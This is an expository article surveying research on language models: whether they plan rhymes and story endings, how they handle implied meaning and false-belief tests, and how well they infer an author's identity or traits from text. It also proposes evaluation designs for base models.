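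Maar and colleagues also tested planning in answers to questions. Steering from "eye" toward "heart" made all 23 models use "an" less and "a" more. They also asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left after four of seven were lost. Steering toward the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb.

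### The last word and the line break

Steering on the last word of the first line has a weakness as a test of planning, because every model that rhymes has to get the sound from that word. If researchers change the word's activations, even a model that doesn't compute the rhyme until the end of the second line will use the new sound. The line break is a better place to test. It has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from earlier tokens before the second line began.

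Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both the base and post-trained versions. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) extended the search to models with up to 70 billion parameters, testing 14 from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They don't specify whether these were base or post-trained.

The first test used probes to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes did much better with activations from the line break than with those from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear advantage, but the largest model in each family did.

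Patching at the line break redirected the rhyme 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but the effect was close to zero in every other model. This was true even in Llama-3.1-70B, where patching the last word redirected the rhyme 86% of the time. The probes had found rhyme information at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but those models apparently didn't use it.

The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each. The 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The result is more convincing because steering, which Ma and Rui tested on more prompts, redirected the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases, and because Maar and colleagues had found the same effect in the same model. Ma and Rui also found that the last word controls the rhyme up to about the thirtieth of the model's 62 layers. Around that point, a few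 attention heads copy the information to the line break, which controls the rhyme from then on.

A correction to another study shows how much it matters where in the text a model is steered. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, steered the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and at first reported a planning site like Claude's. In one prompt, the model had to finish a line that began "And found a hidden passage". Steering toward "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 46%, but only when applied at the last token before the word. In July 2026, Jacopin added that the same change at the line break has no effect in these models, so the experiment shows them settling on a rhyme just before writing it, which is not planning the line.

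### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as planning and where it looked.

| Study | Models | Evidence required | Position tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | The plan causes the later word and makes the preceding words fit it | End of the prompt, or end of the first line | Reliable one-word planning at 8 to 14 billion, little backward planning in couplets |
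| Maar and colleagues | Four families, 1 to 32 billion | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line leads to it more often than chance | Last word or line break, whichever works best | Planning from 1 billion up |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, 0.6 to 70 billion | Patching one position redirects the rhyme | Last word and line break separately | A planning site at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |

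Most of these findings are compatible. A model could use the last word of the first line to choose each word of the second, without copying anything to the line break. Maar and colleagues would count that as planning, but Ma and Rui would find no planning site at the line break. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so their result does not show whether Gemma-3-27B prepares for it in the words leading up to it.

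Hanna and Ameisen disagree more directly with Maar and colleagues about backward planning in couplets, and their test designs probably explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt, so the model could look back at it for the rhyme, and the intervening words added little. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes even slight preparation visible. But their standard is also easier to meet, because a line can pass even if the only word chosen to suit the rhyme is the one just before it. They also measured how early in the line steering began to change the model's predictions, and model sizes differed much less on this measure than on their others.

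### Effects of size and model family

Within a family, larger models usually do better at planning tasks, but planning doesn't begin at a single size. Models with 1 billion parameters already prepare slightly for a rhyme, while Qwen-3 models needed 14 billion to choose "an" reliably. The opposite results for base and post-trained models suggest that different training data could shift these thresholds.

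Gemma2 9B uses the line break to store a plan, while the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not, so size does not explain the difference. One difference is that Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them into one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them separate. Ma and Rui leave the cause open. Storing a plan at the line break is evidently not necessary for rhyming, since Llama-3.1-70B rhymes without it.

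None of these studies tested a base model with more than 100 billion parameters, where users report the most impressive behavior. Such models plausibly plan better, since planning tends to improve with size within a model family, but families differ enough that it is risky to predict how much better from size alone.

### From the end of a line to the end of a story

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break. A twist at the end of a 1,000-word story might be 1,300 tokens away, more than 150 times as far. A couplet also makes planning easier because its form determines roughly where the rhyming word will fall and limits which words would fit. Ordinary prose lacks these constraints, and there Ma and Rui's probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

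Even in couplets, a model may plan only the rhyme sound and not the specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to control whether a line ended in "night" or "light", which rhyme. They could shift the probabilities by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Planning a story requires keeping track of something much more abstract than either word, such as who stole the letter and what the reader should suspect until that is revealed. Evidence that models plan rhymes therefore gives little direct support to claims that they plan stories.

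Studies of longer texts mostly measure coherence, which a model can achieve without planning. The closest comparison by size is in *When Stories Evolve* (2026), which tested five dense Qwen2.5 models as storytellers in simulated worlds. With each doubling of parameters, the models' success at keeping a story going rose by about 19 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably more consistent and did not reliably produce richer stories. The smallest models often produced too little text for a stable measurement. Researchers usually give this kind of task to instruction-tuned models, so the results may not apply to base models.

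Post-training may matter less in short continuations. *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations* (2025) examined whether models keep up a story's threads of related meaning, such as repeated references to the sea, and found no major difference between instruction-tuned models and others. But a model can keep up these references without having planned the story's ending.

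### Tests that need only the text

Users without access to activations can run some of these tests. Testing the choice between "a" and "an" requires only a list of descriptions and one solved example to set the format. The tester should score the two articles separately and also check that the model produces the expected noun when given the correct article, since a model can't plan for "accountant" if it can't produce that word from the description.

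The regeneration test also works on text alone. The model writes the second line of a couplet, the tester removes the first line and the last word of the second, and a model fills in the missing word. Ideally, the same model completes every line, because if each model completes its own, a larger one may score higher just by being better at guessing missing words. The chance level is how often the completions match a rhyme from another couplet.

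A tester can give the model a story's ending in advance and see whether the model prepares for it. The following design is a suggestion that a tester should try on a few stories first. The prompt contains two short finished stories, each with its last line printed above it, then a new last line, such as "She put the spare key back and never told him", and an opening sentence about a woman watering her neighbor's plants. The model writes 300 words, and the tester then adds the new last line, whatever the model has written.

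Before generating any stories, the tester lists three facts that the ending needs. In this example, the facts are that the woman has used a spare key, that a man would want to know about it, and that she has a reason to keep it from him. Readers who don't know which model wrote the story give it one point for each fact it establishes. Mentioning a key isn't enough to earn a point, because a model can copy words from the announced line without preparing for the event. A story that contradicts the ending scores zero.

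Several controls make the score easier to interpret:

- **A second ending.** Each opening has two possible last lines, and the model writes one story for each. Readers score every story against both endings without knowing which one the model saw. If stories average 2.0 points for the announced ending and 0.5 for the other, the preparation score is 1.5. Without this control, an eventful story could score well by accident.
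- **A comprehension check.** The tester takes stories written by people and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the right and wrong last lines. If it cannot tell them apart, a low preparation score may reflect poor understanding.
- **A fixed length.** *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that consistency errors in stories by assistant models increased roughly in line with length. A model that writes more would therefore have more chances to contradict the ending.
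- **Many openings.** One hundred openings with two endings each would give 200 stories per model. As with questions that share a passage, the tester should average the two scores for each opening before calculating the margin of error.

A high preparation score would show that a distant goal affects what the model writes before reaching it, as expected if the model plans backward from that goal. Because the tester supplies the goal, the score would not show whether the model can invent one.

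Testing for a model's own plan is harder. A tester can let the model write a complete story, cut the text before the ending becomes apparent, and have the model continue from there ten times. Reading the same text produces the same activations, so any plan the model had at that point should return. A different model continues the same text ten times for comparison. If the first model repeatedly writes its original ending and the second rarely does, the first may have had a plan that the text did not reveal. The first model may also just tend to write that kind of ending, so the tester should count how often it does so after unrelated openings.

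## Testing whether a model grasps what a text leaves unsaid

A model could prepare carefully for a story's ending and still miss what the story implies. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of whether language models can communicate through implied meaning, calls such meaning subtext. Subtext can occur in a single phrase or throughout a book. "You shouldn't have", said on receiving a present, sounds like a reprimand but usually means "thank you". *Animal Farm* criticizes the Soviet Union under Stalin without mentioning either. A model may understand some kinds of subtext and not others, so it helps to test them separately.

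### Five kinds of unstated meaning

| Kind | Example | Cue | What a careful reader infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied answer | "Did you enjoy the lecture?" "I answered a lot of emails." | People seldom answer emails during a lecture that interests them | She was bored |
| Irony | Rain dripped onto both beds. "Charming place," Ruth wrote in the guest book. | The praise contradicts the facts | Ruth disliked the place |
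| Joke | The hotel was a stone's throw from the beach, to judge by the broken windows. | The windows turn a figure of speech into a literal one | Someone on the beach has been throwing stones |
| False belief | Tom leaves his keys in a drawer and goes out. Nina moves them to a coat pocket. Tom comes back for them. | Tom was out when the keys moved | He will look in the drawer |
| Narrator who hides something | "I never set foot in my neighbor's house, with its hideous green wallpaper." | The narrator knows what the inside looks like | He has been in the house |

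Linguists call an implied answer like this an implicature, and pragmatics is the study of how context shapes meaning. In all five examples, the reader has to combine two pieces of information. For instance, the wallpaper is incriminating only because the narrator has just denied going inside.

### Building a test for a base model

A tester can use the full-answer format, comparing how probable the model finds each ending. The most useful material is a pair of texts that differ in one detail, with two endings that each fit only one of the texts. For example:

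- "Was the lecture any use?" "I answered a lot of emails." She meant that it had been…
- "Was the train journey any use?" "I answered a lot of emails." She meant that it had been…

Of the two endings, "a waste of time" fits the lecture and "productive" fits the journey. A model that links emails with wasted time and ignores the question would choose the same ending both times. It would get half the items right, so the tester should count a pair only if the model gets both texts right. A model that guesses at random would then pass a quarter of the pairs.

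The same method works for the other kinds. If the narrator mentions a hideous green front door instead of wallpaper, he could have seen it from the street. The text can then continue "The detective concluded that the man had" and end with "been inside" or "stayed outside".

Test items should be new, since a model may have seen published ones in training. A model that helped write the items should not take the test. *PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark of implied meaning in English and Mandarin Chinese, follows this rule. Its human baseline comes from ten native speakers of each language, who answered all 60 items in one part of the test. The baseline matters because implied meaning is sometimes ambiguous, and a model should not lose points for a reading that many people share.

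The tester also needs to check that the model can't get the answer through a shortcut. In one test from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a model had to say what color one character thought another character believed a cup to be. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the correct answer was the only color in the text, because it copied that color. Its score fell to 28% when the text also mentioned the cup's true color.

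A simple check is to delete the part of the text that carries the hint and score the endings again. If the model still does much better than chance, the endings themselves reveal the answer.

### Correcting for how probable an ending was anyway

An item can also give the wrong result because one ending is more common in ordinary writing. Suppose that a friend asks Mia, "Did you enjoy the lecture?" and Mia says, "I answered a lot of emails." The text continues "The friend concluded that", and the endings are "she was bored" and "she enjoyed it". The tester scores both endings after this text, then again after a version without Mia's reply. These numbers are invented:

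| Ending | Log-probability with the reply | Without the reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she was bored" | −9.0 | −11.0 | +2.0 |
| "she enjoyed it" | −8.5 | −8.0 | −0.5 |

A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable ending. By the raw scores, the model picks "she enjoyed it", which is wrong. But that ending was already far more probable before Mia said anything. Her reply made "she was bored" about 7.4 times as probable and cut the probability of "she enjoyed it" to about 61% of what it had been. The change therefore picks the right reading:

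change = log P(ending | text with the reply) − log P(ending | text without the reply)

A tester should report both the change and the raw score, because the change shows that the model used the reply in the right way, while the raw score shows that it would still write the wrong ending more often than the right one.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, developed a general form of this correction. A model divides its probability among every possible wording of an answer, so an unusual wording of the right answer can score lower than a common wording of a wrong one. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

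One way to score an answer is to take its log-probability after the full text and subtract its log-probability after a short, neutral text in the same format. For "The bar closed because", the neutral text is "because". On StoryCloze, in which a model chooses between two endings to a short story, this raised the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters from 66.0% to 73.1%. The 175-billion-parameter version rose from 79.3% to 84.0%. The subtraction helped the smaller model more, so the gap between them shrank from 13.3 points to 10.9.

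It does not always help. On HellaSwag, it lowered the largest model's score from 57.6% to 53.5%, whereas dividing by the answer's length raised it to 77.2%. The tester should therefore use practice items to choose the scoring method before seeing the real test results.

### Experiments on implied answers

In 2022, base models of all sizes did badly at understanding implied answers. For *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) collected 600 exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday, Juan says that he has to work, and the text ends "which means no". A second version ends in "yes" instead. The researchers marked a model correct if it gave the right version a higher probability, and they averaged the scores over six wordings of the prompt.

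| Model | No solved examples | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 billion, base | 61.0% | 67.4% |
| Cohere, 52 billion, base | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, base | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| BLOOM, 176 billion, base | 54.2% | 65.4% |
| Cohere, 52 billion, post-trained | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4, size undisclosed, post-trained | 81.8% | 82.0% |

People averaged 86.2%, and guessing would give 50%. Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced an understanding of what a text leaves unsaid. They credited that understanding to a form of post-training in which every example comes with its own instruction. The two Cohere models are the best evidence for this, because one is a post-trained version of the other. Their scores differ by 10 points when they are given five solved examples, but by less than 2 when they are given none.

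The solved examples may mostly have taught the models the format. Two post-trained models scored no lower when the researchers gave them examples with random answers. The researchers did not try this on base models, but GPT-3's rise of 11 points could also have come from learning the format.

None of the base models improved significantly with size when given no solved examples, though some did, slowly, when given several. The researchers extended a straight line through the results of the two largest versions of GPT-3 and estimated that GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people.

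Better training then raised scores much faster than that line predicted. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test on newer base models, without solved examples:

| Base model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 63.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 67.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 71.7% |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 70.5% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 75.5% |

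The smallest Qwen3 model beat GPT-3, which has nearly 300 times as many parameters, by 6.1 points. This lead is uncertain because GPT-3's score varied with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. GPT-3 also scored higher with five solved examples than the small model did with none. But OLMo-2 7B, at 71.7%, beat GPT-3's score with five examples. Newer data and methods could explain this, and so could training on the test exchanges, which come from a dataset published in 2020.

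Yu and colleagues also wrote a harder test of 1,300 items, each with a short exchange and two possible replies that mean much the same thing. In one item, the question is "Are you going to the gym?" The speaker could admit to slacking off lately or answer, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intends and why someone might prefer that reply to the other. GPT-4.1 compares the explanation with a reference that people have checked.

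Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored around 6 out of 10. The two sizes of Llama 3.1 share their training text, and the judge preferred the larger model's explanation 66% of the time. Post-training made more difference than size. The judge preferred the fully post-trained version to the base version 84% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 89% at 70 billion. However, the test requires a clear written explanation, which is the kind of skill post-training teaches. A base model could assign a higher probability to the right reply and still be unable to explain why it is right.

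Training data mattered too. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B scored 6.48, slightly higher than OLMo-2 7B, which scored 6.13. OLMo-2 7B has four times as many parameters, but Qwen3 1.7B was trained on about nine times as much text.

### How scoring can reverse the effect of size

More recent benchmarks often leave out base models. *PILAPS*, for instance, tests eight models, all post-trained. These benchmarks can't show what pretraining alone produces, but one of them reveals a problem that would also affect base models.

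*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a speaker withdraws an implication. For example, Bo asks Aya whether she needs help with anything, and Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This implies that Bo could help by buying them. If Aya adds that Cai must have gotten around to it by now, she withdraws that implication.

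The researchers asked the model whether the implied statement was true or false, with and without the added sentence. The table shows their results for 144 dialogues written for such tests. The first column of results shows how often the model found "true" more probable than "false" without the added sentence. The second shows how often the added sentence made "true" less probable.

| | Accepts the implication | Responds to its withdrawal |
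|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 23% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 81% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 22% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 69% | 88% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 71% | 83% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 67% | 83% |
| People | 91% | 97% |

The larger Llama is 58 points ahead on the first measure, but the two sizes tie on the second. The smaller model seems to have been biased toward answering "false" in this format but still used the hint, much like the model in the invented lecture example.

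The second measure has a weakness, because any extra sentence might lower the probability of "true". The researchers also tried sentences that supported the implication. These raised the probability only about half the time in both Llama models, so some of the 94% probably comes from this effect. The effect can't explain all of it, because supporting sentences would then have lowered the probability about as often as withdrawals did.

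On fifty dialogues from real telephone conversations, Gemma 3's smallest model accepted 70% of the implications as true, compared with 46% for the largest model and 78% for people. But when the researchers removed the dialogue and asked only about the statement, the smallest model accepted 92%. Its high score came largely from a tendency to answer "true". Taken alone, the first score would have wrongly suggested that the smallest model understood conversation better than the largest.

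### Irony, jokes and literary subtext

There is less evidence on irony and jokes. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jennifer Hu and others, in which the largest models nearly matched people on irony, deception and indirect speech. The test by Yu and colleagues includes irony and humor but doesn't label which items use them, so its scores can't show whether a model that explains an indirect reply would also understand a joke.

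Paired texts would separate the two. For irony, the tester can change the facts but keep the praise, so that sunlight falls on the beds instead of rain and Ruth still writes "Charming place". The endings could be "She never went back" and "She booked again for June". For the hotel joke, the tester can replace "broken windows" with "the view from the windows". The endings could be "A boy on the sand was picking up another pebble" and "We could hear the waves from bed". New jokes are important because a model may have memorized the explanation of a famous one.

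Researchers have mostly used longer literary texts to test finished assistants. Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, gave models a complete work of fiction and a passage of criticism about it, and asked them to supply a quotation missing from the criticism. This requires working out what the critic saw in the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62.5% of the 292 examples right, more than human experts did, while the best open-weight model got 29.1%. Google has not disclosed Gemini's size, and the models differ in many other ways, so the gap is little evidence of the effect of size. A model may also remember some of the criticism, which would help it supply the quotation without interpreting the text.

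A teaching page from the University of New Mexico (2026) illustrates the kind of difference that users describe. Its narrator says that Sarah "had been difficult for months" and that he "made sure she understood the consequences". The page shows how post-trained Qwen3 models responded when asked what he was leaving out. The 0.6-billion-parameter model noted that he gave no details but attributed this to restraint or caution. The 14-billion-parameter model pointed out that he was defending himself in advance and that "consequences" could be hiding something serious.

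This is an example rather than an experiment, because the page shows only one answer from each model, and a small model might have given a better one on a second try. The question also includes the hint that the narrator is hiding something, and a small model might miss more without it. A pair like the wallpaper and the front door would test the same ability without the hint.

### Experiments on false beliefs

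The best evidence on base models concerns false belief, because psychologists had already developed careful tests of it for children. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used one of these designs on 41 open-weight models, both base and post-trained. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage. Marta then moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he is there. The text ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "garage" and "fridge".

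Every story mentions each place twice, and the versions vary which place comes first and which comes last. A model therefore can't succeed by repeating the most recent or most frequent place. The 12 stories have 192 versions in all.

The best models scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who took the test. The average model scored 56.4%, not far above chance. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move.

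The researchers then tested whether a model's size, amount of training text or post-training predicted its score. Only size had a significant effect. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 points higher on average. Post-training didn't help noticeably, and the base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the best models.

That trend may not continue at larger sizes. In an additional test of bigger models, the post-trained Llama 3 70B scored highest, at 73.4%, which is no better than OLMo 2 13B. The test used only 12 stories, so small differences between models mean little, and the researchers tested no very large models.

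Steele and colleagues used simpler texts to look for the size at which the ability appears. In a typical one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The text ends "Carol thinks the cup is". Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, while three with about 7 billion succeeded.

The base model Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter Carol saw came first or last. It was relying partly on the last color mentioned. With four solved examples in the prompt, it still scored 87%, but the order no longer mattered. Some of the apparent difference between the 3 and 7 billion parameter models therefore came from the prompt.

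On another task, solved examples did not close the gap between the smaller and larger models. Each prompt includes the statements that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red, followed by a question about either her belief or the real color. Four examples raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model's accuracy to about 95%. The 3-billion-parameter model instead learned a rule based on clause order, and its answers about Anna's belief got worse. This is better evidence of a real difference, although it comes from one model of each size, and another training run might have given a different result.

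### Whether passing shows understanding

A model might pass a false-belief test by working out what the character knows, or by following patterns from the many similar stories in its training text. As Steele and colleagues recount, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved standard tests about as often as young children, and argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict language. Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 that the models' performance fell sharply after trivial changes to the stories. Natalie Shapira and others reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

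Making a container transparent is one such change. A character who reads "chocolate" on an opaque bag of popcorn will expect chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn, so the label should no longer matter. A model that still answers "chocolate" has probably learned how such stories usually go.

A collapse like this shows only that the model that collapsed uses a narrow method. When Steele and colleagues changed a harder test to ask about an object's location instead of a container's contents, the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B still scored 97%. Models with 70 billion parameters or more made no mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 88% to between 57% and 65%, and its answers depended on the order in which the text mentioned the two locations. Kosinski's critics would be right about Llama-3.1-8B, but their objection doesn't explain the other results.

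Evidence from the models' activations also counts against simple word association. The researchers found one part of the activations that holds the color and another that selects whether the answer should follow the character's belief or reality. When they removed the part that selects belief from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect, so the model had evidently learned to distinguish the character's belief from reality.

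A skeptic can reply that this is still a learned regularity, only a more abstract one. The texts are short, follow a few templates and are nearly all about colors. Steele and colleagues don't claim that their results meet philosophers' criteria for belief, and they didn't test whether a model can predict what a character will do. In a 2025 paper, Matthew Riemer and others argue that these benchmarks assume a consistency that language models lack. Psychologists expect a child who passes to use the same understanding elsewhere, but a model that passes may not do so.

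A finding by Trott and colleagues shows how ordinary word patterns can produce humanlike answers. People were more likely to choose the book's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The models had this bias to about the same degree. Writers often use "thinks" when someone is mistaken, so a model could learn the bias from text alone. What John had actually seen affected people's answers much more than any model's, which suggests that people were relying on more than word patterns.

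A comparison of model sizes can measure how many changes to a story each model can handle, without settling what understanding is. A tester can write four versions of each story, such as the original, one with a transparent container, one in a new setting and one with the events described in a different order. A model earns credit only if it gets all four right, which would happen by luck about 6% of the time. If two models score similarly on the original stories but only one keeps its score on the groups of four, that model has learned something broader. This all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate small differences, so the tester should also publish the score for each version.

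### What a failure shows when the prompt may be at fault

A model may give a wrong answer because it missed the implication or because it couldn't handle the form of the test. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that the form of the test affects small models more. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, giving each model the same tasks in an easier and a harder form. To test word prediction, for example, they measured the probability the model assigned to the next word in the easier form, and asked the model which word was most likely to come next in the harder one.

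The harder form lowered scores, and on three of the four tasks it lowered smaller models' scores significantly more. Early in training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model also did much better on the easier forms. None of the four tasks involved implied meaning, but the problem probably applies there too. If so, asking base models to explain a joke would exaggerate a large model's advantage over a small one.

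Even large base models can fail because of the prompt. Steele and colleagues tested beliefs about beliefs with short texts. In one, Ben believes that a cup is blue, but Anna knows that it is red. The correct completion of "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" is "blue". Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, usually giving the true color. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% as a base model and 94% after post-training.

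Even without post-training, the base models could evidently combine what Ben believes with what Anna thinks about it, but they did so only when something in the text led them to. With ordinary solved examples, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 11% and 37%. They scored 99% and 100% when the researchers added a prompt that walked through the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, without stating a rule for choosing the answer.

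The score with help measures what a model can do, but the score without help matters more to someone who plans to write fiction with a base model, because a story doesn't normally remind its reader to work out what each character believes.

Another useful check is to state the hidden meaning openly. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues replaced the sentences that withdrew an implication with ones that denied it outright. On the telephone conversations, Llama 3.1 8B responded correctly 84% of the time, up from 66%. It still got 16% wrong when there was nothing left to infer, so a failure to infer the hidden meaning does not explain all of its original errors.

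GPT-5.4 responded to the outright denial only 50% of the time, which probably reflects the measurement more than the model. The researchers couldn't read its probabilities, so they estimated them from ten answers to each item. If all ten answers were already "false", the denial could not lower the estimate. This must have happened often, since GPT-5.4 had accepted only 44% of these implications before the denial. A tester can avoid the problem by using a base model whose probabilities can be read directly.

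## Testing what a model infers about an author

Writers put hints such as irony into a text on purpose, but they also unintentionally reveal things such as where they grew up or what they do for a living. People who work with base models use the term "truesight" for the ability to pick up such clues and guess who wrote a text, when, why and for whom.

### Why prediction rewards guessing the author

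Suppose that British writers continue "The kettle boiled, so she made" with "tea" 80% of the time and American writers 40%, and that the training text contains equal numbers of both. A model that can't distinguish the two groups does best by giving "tea" 60%, so its penalty is 0.51 when the next word is "tea". A model that uses the spelling "colour" two paragraphs earlier to infer that the writer is British can give "tea" 80%, which cuts the penalty to 0.22. The date and audience also affect which words are likely. The name that follows "President" depends on the year, and a letter to a child uses different words from a letter to a lawyer.

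*Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that models learn to guess the author as a side effect of this training, because the author's identity is the best predictor of the next word. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this argument by training a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others, so knowing an author's habits improves prediction.

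### What users noticed

When GPT-4 base had too little text to recognize Janus, it tended to mistake Janus for a more typical member of the field, with a more conventional background, more formal education or more fanatical views. According to Janus, people who have seen only scattered posts make similar mistakes. The model's mistakes mostly disappeared as the text got longer.

A good predictor would drift toward stereotypes in the same way. Suppose that nine in ten people who write about a subject have a degree, and that each paragraph of a text contains cues twice as likely to come from someone without a degree. The predictor should put the chance that this writer has no degree at 18% after one paragraph, 47% after three and 78% after five. A weaker model that treats the cues as only 1.2 times as likely would put the chance at 22% after five. A tester can look for this difference by giving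 each model the same text at several lengths.

Another user gave GPT-4 base a polished personal text and requested several continuations. One was a second blog post listing the author's beliefs, including some unusual ones that the user held but hadn't thought the text revealed. But it also listed beliefs the user did not hold, and the model missed the user's main interest, AI. Anecdotes like this are hard to score because people remember the correct guesses that surprised them and rarely count the wrong ones.

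In a similar case, a reader had the base version of Llama 3.1 405B fill in the author of a post by the blogger dynomight, and it wrote "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". The extra letters came back when the reader tried again. Dynomight suspects they come from an old subscription form on the blog that spelled the name this way, which would mean the blog was in the model's training data. The reader found base models much better at filling in the author than chat models. A friend of dynomight's who had tried to make various models imitate the blog's style also reported that using this base model mattered most.

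### Janus's measurement

Janus later measured the effect with two signed comments on a post about GPT-4 base, one by Gwern and one by a less prolific commenter. The test compared GPT-4 base with davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training data cutoff. The table shows the probability each model gave to the first token of a commenter's name.

| | After their own comment | After the other person's comment | Ratio |
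|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern, GPT-4 base | 84.6% | 2.4% | 35 |
| Gwern, davinci-002 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 4 |
| Other commenter, GPT-4 base | 5.9% | 0.005% | about 1,100 |
| Other commenter, davinci-002 | 0.01% | 0.003% | 4 |

With other spellings included, GPT-4 base gave a probability of about 92% that Gwern had written Gwern's comment. This is less impressive than it looks beside 5.9%, because the model also gave Gwern 2.4% after a comment by someone else. The ratio corrects for this baseline, as the subtraction did for the reply about the lecture. By this measure, GPT-4 base also learned a great deal from the other commenter's text, although it still ranked three wrong names higher. Gwern's ratio could not have exceeded 42, because a probability can't go above 100%.

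Janus attributes GPT-4 base's advantage to scale, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model. Two comments are also a tiny sample, and Gwern writes so much about language models that the subject alone may have suggested the name.

### Inferring attributes instead of names

A model can guess a writer's age or occupation even if its training data contained nothing about the writer. *Language Models Model Us*, a study partly inspired by Janus's result, found that GPT-3.5-turbo could accurately infer demographic information from essays.

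*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) compared how well nine models could infer personal attributes from 520 Reddit profiles. The eight attributes included location, age, income and place of birth. Llama 2 got 51% right at 7 billion parameters and 66% at 70 billion, while GPT-4 got 85.5%. The models were probably all post-trained, since the researchers gave them instructions. About a quarter of the answers concerned the writer's sex, so guessing sex at random would earn about 13 percentage points. The researchers worked out the reference answers by reading the profiles, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers.

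In one invented example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers often make this maneuver. The inference is easy but requires knowing that fact.

The researchers' difficulty ratings help separate knowledge from reasoning. Level 3 questions needed more reasoning, while level 4 questions often required human readers to search the web. On a subset of the attributes, GPT-4 scored 78% at level 3 and 84% at level 4. There were too few level 4 questions to show that they were easier for GPT-4, but the model evidently contained much of the information that people had to look up.

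Staab and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found that they had memorized only a few common quotes and web addresses. When software removed places, names, dates and ages from the text, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. Many of the remaining clues were regional phrases or other details that the software did not recognize as personal.

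### Three explanations for a correct name

A model may name an author correctly because its training data included the text, because the data included the author's other work, or because it inferred traits that narrow down the possibilities. A test needs a separate control for each of these explanations.

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The text was in the training data | Use unpublished text, or text written after the training data ended |
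| The author is widely known | Use authors who have published little |
| The model inferred traits from style | Ask for attributes instead of names, and give all the authors the same topic |

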